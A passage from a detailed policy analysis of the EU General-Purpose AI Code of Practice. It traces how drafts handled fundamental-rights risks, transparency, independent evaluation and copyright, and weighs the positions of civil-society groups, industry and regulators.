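WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, had joined the criticism of the third draft. In WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, policy manager Bruna Martins dos Santos welcomed the final version as more balanced than the earlier drafts, but remained concerned that the drafters had put companies' interests before civil society's requests for stronger protection of fundamental rights. WITNESS also regretted that the Code lacked a stronger requirement for outside evaluation, and criticised the closed-door talks with industry.

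The European Partnership for Democracy was less enthusiastic. It welcomed the references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation but found them too vague to protect elections. It also objected that Meta could opt out "without consequence". The Act still binds Meta, so that goes too far, but civil society did spend ten months improving a document that one of the largest developers then declined to sign.

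Writers and journalists were the most hostile. On 30 July 2025 a coalition of European creators accused the Commission of favouring the largest AI providers after months of negotiations, according to the European Federation of Journalists, a coalition member. The creators had wanted a tool for enforcing their rights against developers and did not think they had received one.

In *Internet Policy Review*, the political scientists Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón (2026) compared the Code with the AI Act and with an EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. They examined the visions of the future in these documents and who the documents present as entitled to govern AI safety. They describe technology companies as increasingly "co-stewards of regulation", who share the task of governing AI with the EU institutions. They warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving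 the companies it should supervise.

Their comparison supports part of the campaigners' criticism by showing that the Code gives companies a large role in managing risk, though the Act already does that by making developers assess their own models. Because the study compares only texts, it cannot show whether companies obtained this role through the workshops, through pressure on governments, or because the chairs thought developers were best placed to do the work.

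### Who applies the Code now?

The companies that signed the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure everyone applies it the same way. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting on 17 July 2026 and mentions no participants other than the signatories and the AI Office.

The Taskforce discussed topics that would have interested many of the groups, such as how developers can learn about risks from the way people use a model after its release, and what developers must tell rightsholders about the programs that collect training data from websites. It also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which deal with cases where a developer considers moving ahead with more capable models because competitors may be releasing unsafe ones. The AI Office insisted that developers use these clauses only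 in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Digital-rights groups and developers might disagree about what counts as exceptional, but only developers had seats on the Taskforce.

AlgorithmWatch's 2023 complaint therefore fits how the Code is applied better than how it was drafted. Independent experts wrote the text, and civil society could comment on it, however awkwardly. As far as the published account shows, the regulator takes part in the Taskforce but civil society does not. This puts civil society at a disadvantage because many of the Code's measures are general, and their meaning depends on what the AI Office accepts in practice.

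Civil society has a more formal role in the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board. The Forum first met on 19 June 2026, almost a year after the Code appeared. At the Forum's second meeting, in November, the AI Office reported on enforcement and asked members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026). That account does not mention the Code.

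The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. WITNESS has asked the Office to involve civil society and academics, and to update the three chapters separately. Separate updates would let small organisations concentrate on the chapter they know best. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe will still be co-chair of the Forum then, but the AI Office has not committed to asking the Forum for advice on the revision.

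## Must developers assess risks to fundamental rights under the Code?

Under the final Code, the developer of a model with systemic risk must consider whether the model endangers fundamental rights. If the developer concludes that the danger is not systemic, it does not have to assess it further. But every company that signs the Safety and Security chapter must always assess four other risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over autonomous models, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

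Several digital-rights groups wanted the compulsory list of harms to also include discrimination, invasions of privacy, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Discrimination was on the list until the drafters removed it in March 2025.

### How the list changed

| Text | Risks every signatory had to assess | Discrimination | Privacy, CSAM and NCII |
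|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Privacy an optional extra; CSAM and NCII an open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Compulsory | On a second list |
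| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | On the second list | On the second list |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | The developer decides whether the risk is systemic | The developer decides whether the risk is systemic |

Published accounts disagree about when the second list appeared. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues date it to the first draft. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, date it to the second draft and suggest that assessing discrimination risks became optional at the same time.

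The first draft had one list of risks, followed by a sentence that allowed developers to add others. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) added a second list, headed "Additional risks for consideration", but kept discrimination among its five compulsory risks. Three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) moved discrimination to the second list. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for this change.

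The second draft did not make it quite clear what developers had to do with the second list. In one passage they "commit to considering" the additional risks, but in another the drafters only invite them to draw on the list. The third draft was clearer, requiring developers to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, but only if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

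Benifei and seven other negotiators of the AI Act complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become "entirely voluntary". That overstates it, because the third draft contained a conditional duty. But the drafters encouraged this interpretation by referring to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess".

For each compulsory risk, a developer had to define levels of severity in advance, including one it would consider unacceptable. The move also meant that these levels were optional for the other risks. CDT Europe regarded them as red lines and thought they would have been crucial for fundamental rights.

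The treatment of elections also changed. The December entry on manipulation included large-scale election interference as an example. The March entry covered techniques that lead people to make harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, and "risk to democratic processes" appeared on the second list.

### What CDT Europe asked for after the first draft

CDT Europe was already dissatisfied with the list when discrimination was on it. In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe argued that developers would concentrate on whatever risks the Code named, and that the list favoured catastrophic risks for which there was little evidence. It asked the drafters to:

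- drop "large-scale" from the entry on discrimination, because developers might otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities
- drop "illegal", because it is unclear how equality law applies to AI models and because none of the other risks depended on a breach of the law
- add CSAM and NCII
- add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance
- put the risks with the most evidence first, or make clear that the order meant nothing

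The case for dropping "illegal" was good because a developer tests for discrimination by comparing how its model treats different groups, and the test is the same whether or not the difference is unlawful.

The case for dropping "large-scale" was weaker, since the legal definition of systemic risk requires a harm that can spread at scale. The drafters could have met CDT Europe's concern by keeping the word and clarifying that a harm can be large-scale even if the group it affects is small. For example, a model that marks down Roma applicants in a hundred different products does widespread damage.

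CDT Europe pointed to research that had found CSAM in the datasets used to train image models. Models trained on it can produce more. Platforms mostly detect these images by looking for copies of known ones, so their methods are of limited use against newly generated images. On NCII, CDT Europe noted that the Digital Services Act already treats gender-based violence as a systemic risk on the largest platforms, and argued that a similar rule should apply to the models that generate the images.

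CDT Europe admitted that such a rule might lead developers to block material for sex education or make their models worse at producing images unrelated to sex. It therefore wanted the Code to protect free expression explicitly and to define manipulation and disinformation more narrowly, though it also wanted a broader definition of discrimination.

The second draft met few of these requests. It kept both adjectives and put CSAM, NCII, privacy and surveillance on the second list. However, the drafters added that the discrimination entry did not cover the lawful exercise of free expression. They also removed the loss of trust in the media, which CDT Europe had called vague, from the manipulation entry.

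### Does discrimination fit the legal definition?

The drafters gave two reasons in the third draft for shortening the compulsory list in March 2025. They wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws were better suited to some of the risks they had removed, which they called serious.

An explainer published with the draft, quoted in the joint civil-society letter on CDT's website, gave a more practical reason. The stated aim was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of safety framework that many companies already had.

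The legal reason rests on Article 3(65) of the Act, which defines systemic risk. The definition has three parts:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". This can be "due to their reach", or else "due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in one of five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, "or the society as a whole".
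3. It must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

CDT Europe's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025) objects that the draft adds a second condition before developers must assess risks to fundamental rights. A model already has to pass the threshold for systemic risk before Article 55 applies to its developer. Under the third draft, the developer would also have to find that a risk came from whatever made its model more advanced than others. CDT Europe wanted the condition to be the scale of a model's impact instead, because a model that many products depend on amplifies old problems as well as new ones.

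A week later, the negotiators went further. Benifei and his co-signatories came from four political groups in the Parliament and included Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for Spain. They compared the Act with the Digital Services Act and argued that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its reach makes its risks to fundamental rights significant, with no need to narrow them down further.

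The wording does not support this argument. A risk must meet all three parts of the definition, and reach appears only in the second, as an alternative to negative effects. A risk that exists only because many people use a model meets the second part but not the first. The negotiators' recollection of their intentions is useful evidence, but a court would probably give more weight to the text they adopted than to a letter they wrote 15 months after the deal.

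The drafters' conclusion about discrimination was nevertheless wrong, or at least reached much too quickly. It depends on reading "specific to" the most advanced models as something like "found only in" them. The phrase can also mean that advanced capabilities cause a risk or make it considerably worse, and most of the evidence favours this second meaning.

Recital 110, part of the introduction that explains the law, lists the spread of discriminatory content among the systemic risks. It then names risks that international approaches have identified, including "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" and harm to privacy. The same passage names CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control, all of which the drafters put on their compulsory list. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues explain that lawmakers took the recital almost entirely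 from the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. A recital can't override an article, but it can help to explain an unclear word in one.

The Commission's power to designate popular models below the compute threshold also suggests that risks can count even if they are not unique to the most advanced models. Otherwise, designating a model such as DeepSeek's R1 could achieve very little.

The drafters had also interpreted the definition differently in December. The first consideration they list in the second draft for choosing the compulsory risks is that a risk should be specific to high-impact capabilities. They judged that discrimination met this test in December but not in March, although the law had not changed, and they did not explain what had been wrong with their first answer. They kept "discriminatory bias" in the third draft, on a separate list of model tendencies that can be sources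 of systemic risk.

There is some evidence that capabilities can make these harms worse. CDT Europe cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could still be more prejudiced against it. In earlier comments, it had cited a study in which models memorised more of their training data as their capacity grew, which matters for privacy because some of that data is personal. Neither finding shows that every kind of bias or privacy breach grows with capability, and the first may not apply to European languages. But both are the kind of evidence that even the drafters' test required, and a developer could look for similar evidence in its own model.

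A developer therefore has to examine its own model to determine whether a form of discrimination is a systemic risk. It cannot assume that every form is systemic because the model is popular, or rule the risk out in advance because weaker models discriminate too.

CDT Europe made two further arguments about consistency. Developers must report serious incidents, which can include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so it would be odd not to require them to look for such risks beforehand. And the Commission may replace a technical standard that pays too little attention to fundamental rights, yet the same failing would apparently be acceptable in a code. Both are good points, but neither settles what "specific" means. CDT Europe was also wrong that the third draft left out environmental risks altogether, since the second list included them.

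Benifei and his co-signatories also argued that a code of practice should not redefine the essential rules of a law, because under the case law of the EU's highest court only the legislature can adopt them. This is a reason not to treat the Code as the final authority on systemic risk, but it does not mean that the third draft would have released anyone from the law. The drafters acknowledged that a gap in the Code would not remove a developer's responsibility to assess systemic risks. The AI Office had also noted in December that "systemic risk" must have the same meaning for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code.

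### Do other laws cover the rest?

The drafters named four laws that could deal with the risks they had moved. CDT Europe went through them and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for systems apply mainly to high-risk uses. Even there, the provider of a system only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. Most companies that use high-risk systems do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights.
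- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. The EU's data-protection authorities have said that they will decide this case by case, and they have left developers to judge which safeguards they need.
- The Digital Services Act does require assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only develops models has no such duty.
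- The Digital Markets Act has no rules on fundamental rights and does not require anyone to assess them.

CDT Europe was right about the Digital Markets Act, which is a strange law to rely on for protection against discrimination. On the GDPR, it argued partly that the Code could have helped. Data-protection authorities had described possible safeguards without prescribing any, and the Code could have made them common practice.

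CDT Europe's claim about high-risk systems goes a little too far. It wrote that the provider's duty would not cover a risk that stems from the underlying model, because redesigning the system is unlikely to change the model. But a company that sells a recruitment program could, for example, reduce some of the model's bias by hiding applicants' names from it.

Supporters of the third draft also argued that risks to fundamental rights show up more clearly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should assess the risks. The signatories of the joint letter published by CDT, who included frontier-safety advocates as well as digital-rights groups, replied that these risks depend on how developers train and fine-tune their models, and that one company's duty does not cancel another's. They cited MLCommons, an engineering consortium that has published a taxonomy of hazards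 for general-purpose models, as proof that developers can identify hazards.

The example proves less than they wanted, because a developer can name a hazard without being able to measure it. Some discrimination also arises only from how an organisation uses a system, as Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch told the Bundestag in 2022.

The second draft had dealt with this problem sensibly. Its drafters accepted that a developer might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. That would have justified leaving some of the work of reducing risks to downstream companies, but not letting the developer skip the assessment.

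### A biased model in a product that is not high-risk

Suppose a developer's most advanced model associates the mistakes of non-native speakers with unreliability. A software company uses the model in a program that reads enquiries about rental flats and suggests whom a letting agency should invite to a viewing. The Act's high-risk list includes recruitment and credit scoring but not private letting, so the program is not high-risk.

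The software company therefore has no duty under the AI Act to check whether its program discriminates, and neither does the letting agency. The developer's duty depends on how one reads the definition:

- If systemic risks are only those found in the most advanced models, the developer can point out that weaker models have the same prejudice. It does not have to assess the risk, and nobody else in the chain has to do so under the Act.
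- If reach is enough, as the negotiators argued, the developer must assess whether its widely used model discriminates, and must reduce the risk for every product built on it.
- If a risk counts when advanced capabilities cause it or make it worse, the developer has to find out whether they do. Perhaps the model notices small mistakes that a weaker one would miss, or perhaps more companies trust it with such decisions because it writes so well. The developer can't answer this without testing the model.

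A rejected tenant would still have rights in each of these cases. EU law forbids racial and ethnic discrimination in housing. The GDPR also governs what the agency does with her message and may require it to assess the risks of using the program. But the agency cannot see how the developer trained the model. The tenant probably does not know that a program read her enquiry, and if she never hears back, she has little reason to suspect discrimination.

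In the recruitment case, the software company will at least have duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. The gap is clearer with the letting program, because the developer is the only company the Act could require to look for the bias.

### What the final Code requires

The final chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, no longer has a list of "selected" risks and a list of "other" ones. A developer that signs it has to do the following:

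1. It draws up a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, it must base this list on types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights. It also has to take into account what it knows about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, along with relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
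3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four specified risks, whatever it has decided about the others.
5. It develops scenarios for every systemic risk it has identified, evaluates the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must reduce the risk and assess it again.

The developer in the letting example would therefore have to consider risks to fundamental rights and analyse any that could be systemic. This is stricter than the third draft, which required developers to consult the second list only "as appropriate". Torchio and Goodger note that signatories must document the process in their reports to the AI Office. A developer that dismisses discrimination without good reasons at least risks having to defend its decision to a regulator.

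The Code always requires a full assessment of the four specified risks, but it requires one for discrimination or a breach of privacy only if the developer decides at the third step that the risk is systemic. ALLAI, which had taken part in the drafting, welcomed the end of the two lists, but it was too generous in writing that the Code no longer treated risks to fundamental rights as secondary. Torchio and Goodger similarly wrote that the final version makes no distinction between systemic risks. This is true once a developer has identified them, but the dispute was always about which risks developers had to identify.

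The drafters gave developers a better procedure for answering this legal question but did not settle it, so it arises again at the third step. In cases of doubt, signatories must interpret the Code's appendix on systemic risks in light of Article 3(65), so a developer can still argue that a bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

The AI Office has some influence over that answer. It could publish research on discrimination by advanced models or send it to the signatories, who would have to take it into account at the first step. A decision by the AI Office or a court on what "specific" means would have more influence, and would also affect companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. Torchio and Goodger want the next revision of the Code to broaden its list of systemic risks, and they give discrimination as an example.

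The groups disagreed about whether the Code should require a definition of an unacceptable level of risk. CDT Europe had welcomed this requirement in the third draft. ALLAI was glad that the threshold was removed, because it implied that systemic risks below it were acceptable. But ALLAI criticised the final Code for keeping the idea of acceptable systemic risk at all, arguing that commercial companies should not decide what risks society must accept.

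ALLAI's objection is reasonable, but its position that no systemic risk is acceptable would be hard to apply to discrimination. Every large language model probably has some bias, and no developer could prove that its model had none, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. ALLAI also suggested, more practically, that a company should have to show what public benefit justifies releasing a model despite its risks.

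Signatories must also report violations of fundamental rights once they know that their model was involved. According to ALLAI, they have 15 days to do so. Reporting helps only if someone notices the violation, and people are less likely to notice a biased suggestion about a flat than a cyberattack.

### What have companies assessed in practice?

The evidence is indirect. In March 2025, the signatories of a joint letter published by CDT examined the safety frameworks cited in the drafters' explainer, linking to those of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They wrote that only one framework set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way, but did not say which. They also wrote that Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination.

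Those frameworks predate the final Code, so they don't show what the companies do now. But ALLAI thought the Code largely formalised what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. If ALLAI was right, the companies may have had to change little about which risks they prioritise.

A later document, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), provides similar evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, based the example primarily on the Safety and Security chapter. The imaginary developer in the example aims to address "potential catastrophic risks". METR is not a signatory and may simply have chosen the risks it knows best, but a company that adapted the example would begin with a document written to address catastrophic risks.

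Developers can also test for bias outside these frameworks. The Code requires them to reduce unacceptable systemic risks, but a bad result on one of these other tests need not trigger that requirement.

The AI Office can find out much more easily than anyone else whether signatories have classified discrimination as a systemic risk. Under Samwald and colleagues' text, the Office receives each company's unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. As ALLAI pointed out, outsiders may get only a summary or a redacted version.

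### A ban for one of the harms

Lawmakers have since dealt with CSAM and NCII in another way, through a ban that the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. People often call it the ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, but it also covers some general image generators.

The ban avoids the argument about Article 3(65) because it applies to AI systems, regardless of how much computing power went into the underlying model or whether its capabilities are among the most advanced. A small company that builds a nudification app on a freely available image model falls under the ban, even if the model is far below the threshold for systemic risk. The Code would not have covered the company, and probably not the model's developer either.

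The ban may not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights without offering a finished product. Yet Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argued that developers are often the only ones who can search the training data and remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Researchers found CSAM in the LAION-5B dataset because it was open to outsiders, which most training datasets are not. The Code therefore still matters for the most advanced models. Torchio and Goodger list CSAM among the risks that signatories must analyse to see whether they are systemic.

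The drafters argued in 2025 that other parts of the AI Act could handle the risks they had moved off the compulsory list. That argument is now much stronger for these images because lawmakers have added the missing rule, but they have not done the same for discrimination or privacy.

A similar ban on biased models would be harder to write. A single picture can show that an app undresses people without their consent, but to find out whether bias explains an unanswered enquiry about a flat, somebody would have to compare how the model treats many people. The developer is usually in the best position to do that before the model reaches the market.

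## What did the groups ask of the Code on disclosure, outside assessment and training data?

Developers largely decide which risks to fundamental rights they assess, so everyone else depends on what they disclose. The groups asked for published safety reports, independent testing, openness about training data, and more information for companies that build on a model. The final Code partly met some of these requests but mostly left developers to decide what to publish.

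### What a company needs to know about the model it builds on

The first draft of the Code required developers to document how they had designed, trained and tested a model, but much of this would have gone only to the AI Office. In its comments on that draft, CDT Europe asked for downstream providers to receive it too. The recruitment program described earlier shows why the company that sells it might need each item:

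- **The design and training of the model, including what the developer optimised it for.** If the people who rated the model's answers during training preferred confident, polished prose, the model may also prefer applicants who write that way.
- **The checks for unsuitable or biased data.** A bias in the training data can carry over into the ranking program, and the company cannot search data it does not have.
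- **The tests, their results and their known limits.** A developer may have tested for bias against women but not against people with foreign names.
- **The attempts to fix any problems, and how well they worked.** If the developer did nothing, the company has to deal with the problem alone.

The company can also test its own program, and for a single use such as recruitment it will often learn more from testing than from a general account of the training. But it cannot test for everything, and the developer's records would help it decide what to test.

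Developers objected to this much detail. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the Bundestag's lobby register, warns that the documentation could expose trade secrets, such as how a model's architecture departs from standard practice. It also argues that companies have no standard way to report how they deal with problems in their data, so readers could misinterpret the answers.

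The concern about trade secrets is reasonable for an unusual architecture, which a competitor could copy. It is much less convincing for a bias test, since a competitor gains little from learning that another developer's model scores people with foreign names lower. CDT Europe had also suggested that developers explain how to read their results, to prevent misinterpretation.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced a standard form for the documentation, in which developers would describe any methods they had used to deal with biased, illegal or personal data. CDT welcomed this but complained that developers did not have to share any of these descriptions with downstream providers. Under the draft, those providers were to receive any further information they needed to understand the model, but CDT doubted that developers would volunteer it.

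The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) still reserves for regulators two of the items that CDT Europe wanted: the description of the training process, including what the model is meant to optimise, and the reasons for the main design choices. Downstream providers receive more basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, the type of training data and the broad categories it came from.

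The form recommends only 400 words on the training process and 200 on the design choices. Descriptions this short would be unlikely to reveal a trade secret, but the recruitment company would not have learned much from them.

The division between regulators and downstream providers largely follows the Act, which has a separate annex for each. The annex for downstream providers does not mention bias checks, but it only sets a minimum. Article 53 also requires developers to give these providers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and the drafters could have used that requirement to ask for more.

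The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* added a 14-day deadline for developers to answer a downstream provider's request for necessary information, except in exceptional circumstances. However, the provider now has to ask, which is difficult if it does not know what the developer has found, and the developer may still protect its trade secrets.

The drafters also shortened how long developers must keep old versions of the documentation. BEUC had praised the third draft for requiring developers to keep them until ten years after withdrawing a model. In the final version, the ten years begin when the model goes on the market. This makes little difference if developers replace their models every year or two.

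Outsiders can't easily tell how well developers have kept these promises since August 2025, because the documentation is confidential. Meta and xAI, which did not sign the Transparency chapter, must still give downstream providers information under Article 53, but neither has committed to the 14-day deadline.

### Publishing frameworks and model reports

CDT Europe had noticed another way for test results to reach companies downstream. The first draft indicated that developers should publish their safety reports, and those companies could have read them like anyone else. Later drafts concerned two documents, a framework that explains how a developer manages systemic risks and a model report that gives the results for a particular model and the reasons for releasing it. The rule on publishing them changed as follows:

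- **Second draft, December 2024:** According to CDT, the drafters encouraged developers to publish both documents. Developers could remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would increase systemic risk.
- **Third draft, March 2025:** The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required developers to publish information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks".
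- **Final Code, July 2025:** The European Commission's text of the Safety and Security chapter keeps this condition and requires only a summary. For a model report, the summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms.

CDT wrote in March that the third draft made non-disclosure "the default, and information-sharing the exception". This was a fair description, although the second draft had only encouraged developers to publish. Under the third draft, a developer that published nothing could say that publication was unnecessary, when previously it would have been ignoring a recommendation.

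WITNESS thought the third draft had "heavily eroded" the transparency provisions. It wanted a general requirement of transparency across all uses of general-purpose AI, and it wanted people to be able to tell when AI had produced a text or image and which model had been used. The Act requires providers of deepfake tools to disclose that their output is artificial, but WITNESS expected them to struggle without help from the developers of the underlying models. Such disclosure would help people identify a fake video, but it would not cover how the developer had tested the model.

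The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that took part in three of the four working groups, complained that developers had to disclose only their "contact details". The third draft's transparency section required them to publish only those details, but it also required them to give documentation to downstream providers. The Act separately requires a public summary of training data. CAIDP wanted the drafters to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" throughout.

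Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) expressed concern that the weaker transparency requirements would hurt smaller organisations, which are less able than large companies to obtain information by negotiating.

The second draft had already allowed developers to redact details that could help someone get around a safeguard or show competitors how a company trains its models. Both were good reasons to withhold parts of a report, but neither explains why the drafters changed the rule for everything else.

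The work involved in reporting is a better argument for requiring fewer reports than for keeping them secret. The paper in the lobby register had objected to assessments every six months, arguing that safety researchers would spend their time on redundant documents. Under the final Code, developers must update the AI Office every six months only on their most capable models, and not if the model is unchanged or they are about to replace it. Small companies may write shorter reports.

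The AI Office has much better access to information about models than the public does. It receives the full model report by the time a model goes on the market, with no redactions unless national-security law requires them. It can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

The developer initially decides whether publication is necessary. A researcher who disagrees has to argue that the public needs a report without knowing what is in it. But the Code's wording allows a broader interpretation, because outside researchers can help assess risks and need information to do so. The AI Office could adopt that interpretation without changing the Code.

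Until it does, a missing summary does not prove that a signatory has broken its promise, because the signatory may have judged publication unnecessary. Signatories also don't have to publish anything about a model they consider as safe as one they have already assessed.

### Who checks the developer's assessment?

The first draft included a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The third draft required developers to obtain an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before release, unless the model was "sufficiently safe", and to help outsiders examine the model afterwards.

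CDT welcomed this requirement but noted that assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had selected, and did not have to check whether it had left any out.

Suppose the developer of the model in the recruitment program decides that bias against foreign names is not a systemic risk. It hires outside experts to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They correctly find the safeguards adequate, but nobody has compared how the model treats applicants with different names. The experts could raise the question, but the developer decides what it pays them to investigate.

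WITNESS was more concerned about the exemptions from outside assessment. It criticised the third draft for excusing developers that had enough expertise of their own or whose model was "similarly safe" to another one. It wrongly called such concessions unprecedented in the regulation of other industries. EU law lets manufacturers of many products check their own compliance, and does the same for most high-risk AI systems.

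WITNESS also wanted outside assessments of all general-purpose models, which would have gone far beyond what Article 55 requires. A volunteer project could hardly have paid for one.

Industry associations called the outside assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The paper in the lobby register gives more specific reasons. The second draft would have had developers give evaluators computing power, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to their models. The writers replied that companies normally give access only to selected assessors, under strict security and confidentiality rules. They wanted the Code to recognise other methods, such as bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws).

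The security concern is serious because evaluators may need a version of the model with few safeguards, which would be dangerous if stolen. To address this, the final Code lets developers provide access on their own premises and requires evaluators to have proper security. It mentions bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release, but they do not replace outside evaluation.

The exemption for in-house expertise has gone from the rules on evaluating models, though a similar one remains for outside reviews of cybersecurity. Two exemptions from outside evaluation before release survive:

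- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.** It must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and the developer must know of no change that would materially increase the risk.
- **The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

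The exemption for similar models makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But a model that was on the market before July 2025 can also serve as the reference, even if no outsider ever assessed it. This matters less as models improve, because a more capable new model will not qualify for the exemption. Similarity is harder to judge for bias, because a developer that has never tested for bias will not know whether two models differ in it.

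The final Code also narrows outside assessment before release. The third draft called for independent assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model. The final version requires only the tests, and still only for risks the developer has identified.

Researchers have a better chance of finding a missed risk after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Developers may not punish evaluators who follow the rules for publishing their findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

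Developers choose these evaluators but must publish the criteria they use. The Code also defines independence, which the Mozilla Foundation had found missing from the Parliament's 2023 text. An evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or in its operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. A researcher who studies discrimination could apply for access, but the Code ties this access to monitoring systemic risks, so a developer might turn her down if it did not consider discrimination a systemic risk.

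A developer that uses no outside evaluator before release must justify this to the AI Office. It does not have to include the justification in the public summary, so other people may never find out which exemption it relied on.

### Copyright and the sources of training data

EU copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightsholders have opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The usual method is the Robot Exclusion Protocol, in which a website owner uses a file to specify which pages automated crawlers should not visit.

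COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and the rights of users, counts Open Future among its members. It wanted creators to be able to opt out and to check whether developers had respected their choice, but it did not want copyright to restrict what people could do with AI. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) and Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* describe how the copyright chapter changed:

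| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs by methods other than the Robot Exclusion Protocol | Best efforts to comply | Best efforts to comply | A duty to comply with suitable standards and widely adopted methods |
| Datasets from other companies | Checks before signing a contract, and efforts to obtain assurances | Efforts to find out whether crawlers had respected the protocol | No measure |
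| Output that infringes copyright | Best efforts to prevent output identical or recognisably similar to protected works | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Proportionate technical safeguards against infringing copies |
| A public summary of the developer's copyright policy | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |

COMMUNIA and rightsholders had both asked for the stronger duty on opt-outs, and the final Code included it. A musician whose songs are on a streaming service does not control the service's instructions to web crawlers. Under the Code, she may be able to opt out through metadata attached to her songs, once that method is an accepted standard or widely used.

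WITNESS had warned against this use of metadata. It mentioned C2PA, a technical standard for showing where an image or video comes from. C2PA's designers had expressly excluded rights management from its purpose. WITNESS feared that using such standards for copyright could expose personal information and protect only people with the technical skills to use them. It objected to particular standards, so the EU could still agree on another one.

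COMMUNIA sided with developers on infringing output. It feared that strict rules against similarity would require filters, which could block lawful uses such as parody and quotation. In *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA welcomed the move from similarity to memorisation. The chairs later dropped that term too, because it has no legal definition. COMMUNIA also supported the provision that developers of open-source models must warn users against infringement but do not have to prohibit it in their licences.

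The chapter says little about data that developers get by means other than web crawling. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) gives the example of Meta, which used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download large collections that included pirated books. The third draft's rule against crawling piracy sites would not have covered this. COMMUNIA cites Open Future's argument that confining opt-outs to web crawling makes no sense, since the real concern is how developers use the data in training.

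The drafters then widened this gap by deleting the checks on datasets from other companies. COMMUNIA reports that the chair attributed the change to criticism from every category of participant. Developers had complained about having to prove that they complied with copyright law, which the paper in the lobby register called a reversal of the burden of proof. Checking the origin of every work in a large dataset would be expensive, but the third draft required something closer to asking the supplier how it had collected the data, which would have cost much less.

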